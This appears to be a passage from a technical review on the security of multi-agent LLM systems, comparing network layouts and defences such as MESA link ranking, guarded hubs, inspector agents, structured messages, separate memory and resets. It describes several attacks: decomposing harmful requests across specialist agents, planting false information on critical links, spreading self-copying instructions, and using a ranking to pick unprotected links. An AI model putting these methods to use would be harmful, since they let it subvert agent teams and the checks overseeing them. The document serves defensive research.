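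| Task | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Writing code | 9% | 18% | 43% | 21% |
| Operating a desktop computer | 5% | 9% | 16% | 14% |

The study tested direct misuse by a user, so these rates don't measure spread between agents, but they show how a layout can hide a harmful goal. In the browser star, a coordinator split the request into small steps that looked harmless to the agents carrying them out. In the coding chain, the request reached later agents as an ordinary design to implement. Agents in the mesh could see the whole goal, but the browser mesh completed only 81% of legitimate tasks, compared with 95% to 98% for the chain and star.

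*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) examines leaks of private information in stars, hierarchies and fully connected groups. It also finds that the ranking of these designs depends on the model and the software, and that adding agents does not steadily increase exposure.

### The case for moderate density

Links between agents spread good answers as well as bad ones. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They started with a complete network of six GPT-3.5 agents and removed links at random until only a chain remained.

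The researchers took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the team's final answer became wrong. The wrong answer's effect was strongest in the complete network and up to 19% weaker in the chain. For another 500 questions that the team had answered wrongly, they gave one agent the right answer. This helped least in the chain, and the effect was 10.5% larger in the complete network. Overall accuracy was highest at a density between those of the chain and the complete network.

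The measure gives less weight to agents with many links, which lowers the scores of dense networks. The complete network still scored higher, so the difference in how often answers flipped must have been larger than the difference in scores.

Shen and colleagues recommend giving accurate agents more links and error-prone agents fewer. This requires knowing which agents are accurate on the question at hand. It could also create a trusted hub, the position an attacker would most like to hold. In Shen and colleagues' test, two existing methods for choosing links automatically, AgentDropout and AgentPrune, did no better than random networks of moderate density.

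The best density of links probably depends on how often agents are wrong and how well they recognise a good answer. Agents that can test each other's programs can safely have more links than agents that must take each other's answers on trust.

### MESA: finding the links that matter

After choosing a network's shape, a company still has to decide which links to check. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks the links in a network by how much damage false information on each would do. The method needs a diagram of the network and some ordinary tasks, but no record of past attacks.

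MESA combines eight measures for each link. Six come from the diagram:

- the share of shortest paths between agents that use the link
- how long a detour is if the link is closed
- whether there is any detour at all
- the number of links out of the sender
- the number of links into the receiver
- the total number of links of whichever of the two has more

The first three raise a link's score, and the last three lower it because well-connected agents have more chances to compare messages. The other two measures come from running tasks. They are how much accuracy falls when the link is removed, and how much it falls when the link's messages are replaced with uninformative filler. The software ranks the links on each measure from 0 to 1 and averages each link's eight ranks.

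To test the ranking, the researchers rewrote the messages on one link at a time to contain plausible but false information. An attack succeeded if a task that had previously succeeded now failed. The study covered customer service, software development and debate, with five open models and eight network layouts. The main ranking test used customer service, where five agents with different information and powers handled 20 cases such as refunds and repairs.

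The worst 20% of links accounted for 59% of successful attacks. When each method could choose 10% of links, MESA's choices accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 39.6% for the best possible choice, 16.9% for the diagram measures alone and 15.5% for random choice. Random choice exceeded 10% because the number of links was rounded up, so in a chain of four links, each method could choose one, or 25%.

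The diagram measures were hardly better than chance because a diagram cannot show whether a message contains the only copy of a customer's purchase date or repeats information every agent already has. Removing or blanking a link shows the difference.

Choosing which links to check helps only if the check works. Li and colleagues added a detector that compared each message with the receiver's other evidence. It prevented 32.2% of attacks when used on the 20% of links that MESA ranked highest, compared with 14.0% on randomly chosen links. Checking every link prevented only 34.0% and reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks from 93.3% to 90.9%. Checking only the links MESA ranked highest therefore provided nearly all of the detector's protection, but the detector still missed about two thirds of the attacks.

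The ranking can also help an attacker. In one test on chains, rings and stars, the defender protected two links and the attacker corrupted three. An attacker that knew only the ranking succeeded 9.2% of the time, because it chose the protected links. An attacker that also knew which links were protected succeeded 58.3% of the time. When the defender instead chose its two links at random from the top four before each run, the better-informed attacker's success rate fell to 47.8%, but the other attacker's rose to 12.8%.

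The network's shape also affected the results. In customer service, false information on a single link succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a complete network. The rates were much lower in debates, where all the agents had the same question and could work out the answer themselves.

MESA ranks links by how much damage an attacker could do through them, without accounting for how likely the attacker is to reach them. Internal links were often the most damaging and the hardest to reach. When the attacker could use only realistic entry points, protecting the highest-ranked one cut the attacker's success rate in the star network from 16.3% to 10.4%, but made no difference in the ring or complete networks. MESA also tests links one at a time. If two links carry the same fact, removing either may do no harm, so both could get a low score even though an attacker who corrupted both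 would leave no correct copy to check against.

### When more links are dangerous

These results, and the models before them, seem to disagree about density. They concern different kinds of spread and rest on different assumptions.

| What spreads | Assumption | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying instruction | Every link adds a fixed risk | Spread increases |
| A self-copying instruction | Each sender divides a fixed budget among its links | The threshold stays the same, and outbreak size changes little |
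| A single wrong answer | Agents compare several answers, and most of the others are right | Spread often decreases |
| An argument from an attacker that never gives up | Agents move towards what their neighbours say | The result depends on the attacker's share of what each agent hears |
| A convention that a fixed minority opposes | Agents copy what recent partners did | The convention is often harder to overturn, but not for every model |

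The first two rows explain the contrast in the six-agent calculation. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) restates the eigenvalue rule for a fixed risk per link. Under that rule, a spread dies out if the ratio of transmission to repair is below 0.5 in a ring, or below 0.2 in a complete network of six agents. Under the fixed-budget theorem in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, this difference disappears if all agents are equally susceptible.

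An operator can tell which rule is closer to the truth by checking whether agents with more links send more messages in total. If they do, a new link adds exposure.

The last row covers the naming games of Passaro and colleagues, where fully mixed populations were often harder to tip than sparse ones. A likely reason is that in a sparse population, a fixed minority can win over a small neighbourhood whose members then mostly meet each other, whereas in a fully mixed one, new converts keep meeting the old majority. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also reports that topology and movement between encounters affect tipping. These results don't make a fully mixed network safe against a self-copying instruction, which needs only one contact to spread.

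A company may face several of these at once. Extra links to the agent that makes the final decision can help it notice a wrong figure, but they also give a planted instruction more ways to reach it. The company could keep those links but prevent the messages sent over them from functioning as instructions.

### Fewer links and guarded hubs

Removing links leaves fewer routes for a flaw to spread. In the six-agent calculation, changing a complete network into two groups removes eight of its 15 links. If each link has a fixed risk, this halves the average spread from 5.0 agents to 2.5. With a fixed budget, the average falls only from 2.4 to 2.2. Shen and colleagues' results also suggest that removing some links can improve accuracy.

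Cutting too many links leaves agents dependent on a single source, which made the linear systems fragile in Huang and colleagues' tests. Agents may also still be able to reach each other through a shared file or login after a link is cut. It is usually better to remove links that can pass on instructions or permissions than links that give a decision-maker independent evidence.

Guarding a hub lowers the chance of transmission where many routes meet, so protecting hubs takes far fewer guards than protecting agents at random. Experiments support focusing on hubs. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports simulations in which the three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 agents. Chataigner and colleagues found much larger effects from the centre of a star network than from its edge.

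A guard has to check what the hub sends as well as what it receives. Suppose a filter in the six-agent star lowers the chance that an edge agent compromises the hub from 0.4 to 0.04. A compromise that starts at the edge then affects 1.1 agents on average instead of 2.0. One that starts at the hub still affects 3.0, because the filter checks only what the hub receives. An attacker might compromise the hub directly through its tools or by tampering with its standing instructions.

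Huang and colleagues tested a "Challenger" instruction, which told agents to question the messages they received, and an "Inspector", an extra agent that reviewed and corrected messages. Together they recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to a faulty agent in the two most vulnerable systems. The tests used mistakes in the agents' work, not text designed to take over the Inspector.

An inspector that reads everything is itself a hub. If it fails, work may stop, and if an attacker controls it, every agent may trust what it approves. Yang and colleagues warn that wide oversight can detect more while concentrating sensitive information and control in one place. A backup hub helps only if it uses a different model, login and instructions. Keeping the checking software separate from the agent that assigns work limits what an attacker gains by taking over either one.

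### One-way links and structured messages

A one-way link, like the one from the Researcher to the Planner in the office system, removes routes in the other direction.

A one-way design also stops corrections from traveling back. A reviewer at the end of the chain can reject bad work but cannot ask the first agent what it meant. Feedback may justify the extra route. In Chataigner and colleagues' ring, the last agent sent its decision back to the first, which then revised its earlier answer. This final decision changed less after a biased answer than the chain's final decision did. A one-way design also fails if it has a return path missing from the diagram, such as the notes file through which the Coder reaches the Reader.

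Structured messages lower the transmission probability by limiting what a message can contain. If the Researcher may send only a product name, a price and a date, the message has little room for a planted instruction. The Researcher can still send a wrong price. A "comments" field would make room for planted instructions again, since the next model reads whatever is in it.

Messages can also leave out too much context. In Hagag and colleagues' browser test, a single agent completed 10% of harmful requests, but teams of two to four specialists completed 27% to 38%. The specialists received isolated instructions and could not see what they were for. A better format would give each agent the purpose of the task and the identity of whoever authorised it, in fields that other agents cannot edit. Yang and colleagues note that if a summary or handover drops this information, the whole sequence can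 be unsafe even when every exchange is valid on its own.

The evidence that structured messages limit spread is less direct than the evidence for changing the network's shape. Hagag and colleagues changed the agents' tools and roles along with their instructions, so their result does not isolate the effect of narrower messages.

### Separated memory

Giving each agent its own memory keeps flaws from spreading through shared storage. It can also limit how long a planted text survives, because there are fewer places to search and clean. Jing and colleagues argue that a compromise is much harder to undo once shared memory is involved.

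Experiments on shared memory give mixed results. Hagag and colleagues compared private memory with a full shared history in two network shapes and three kinds of task. Sharing the history consistently reduced harmful behaviour in only one of the six combinations, a mesh network doing coding tasks, where completed harmful tasks fell from 20.6% to 15.0%. It increased harmful behaviour in two combinations and had no clear effect in three. It also raised the mesh network's success on legitimate browser tasks from 81% to 98%, so keeping memory private can make a network less useful.

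The effect of shared memory also depended on the model. In the browser star, shared memory raised the rate of completed harmful tasks from 35% to 45% for a Llama model and lowered it from 3% to 1% for GPT-5.4. The extra context may help a weaker model carry out a harmful plan but help a more capable one recognise that the plan is harmful.

These tests did not include poisoned memory, the main reason to keep agents' memories separate. Even with private memory, an agent can copy planted text into a message, and the receiver may then save it. A compromise is to let agents read a shared record but let only a few write to it, with the source attached to each entry. Those few agents then need the same protection as a hub.

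### Different models and faster resets

Using different models reduces correlation, but attacks often transfer between models, and agents that share prompts or sources of evidence can still fail together.

Using different models helps most where an attack has to get past several agents or win a vote, but it can do harm where compromising any one agent is enough to get in. Suppose two agents read outside mail, and an attack succeeds against a strong model 1% of the time and against a weaker one 10% of the time. If both agents run on the strong model, the chance that at least one is compromised is at most 2%. Replacing one of them with the weaker model raises it to at least 10%. A safer arrangement puts the most resistant models at the entry points and uses a different strong model for checks further in.

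The experiments on network shape provide little evidence about teams that mix different models. NetSafe, *Corrupting Ties* and MESA each ran all the agents in a network on the same model. This made the shapes easier to compare, but it may also have made errors spread more easily than they would in a mixed team.

Faster resets increase the repair rate. If the risk per link is fixed, the threshold in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* implies that a complete network of six agents needs repair 2.5 times as fast as a ring to stop the same spread. The formula is only a rough guide for so few agents, but it shows how extra links can cancel out the benefit of faster repair.

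Neighbours can sometimes do part of that repair. In Chataigner and colleagues' dense networks, agents whose first answer had been replaced with a biased one moved back towards their usual decisions after another round of discussion. If the attacker persists, a reset is still necessary, because discussion keeps exposing agents to the same source.

A reset fails if the agent reloads the planted text from a file or if a neighbouring agent sends it again. Resets can also erase corrections and unfinished work. Resetting linked agents together, after cleaning the files they share, avoids reinfection from within the group but stops more work at once. Dividing the network into separate groups reduces this disruption, because the operator can close the few links between them and restart one group while the others continue.
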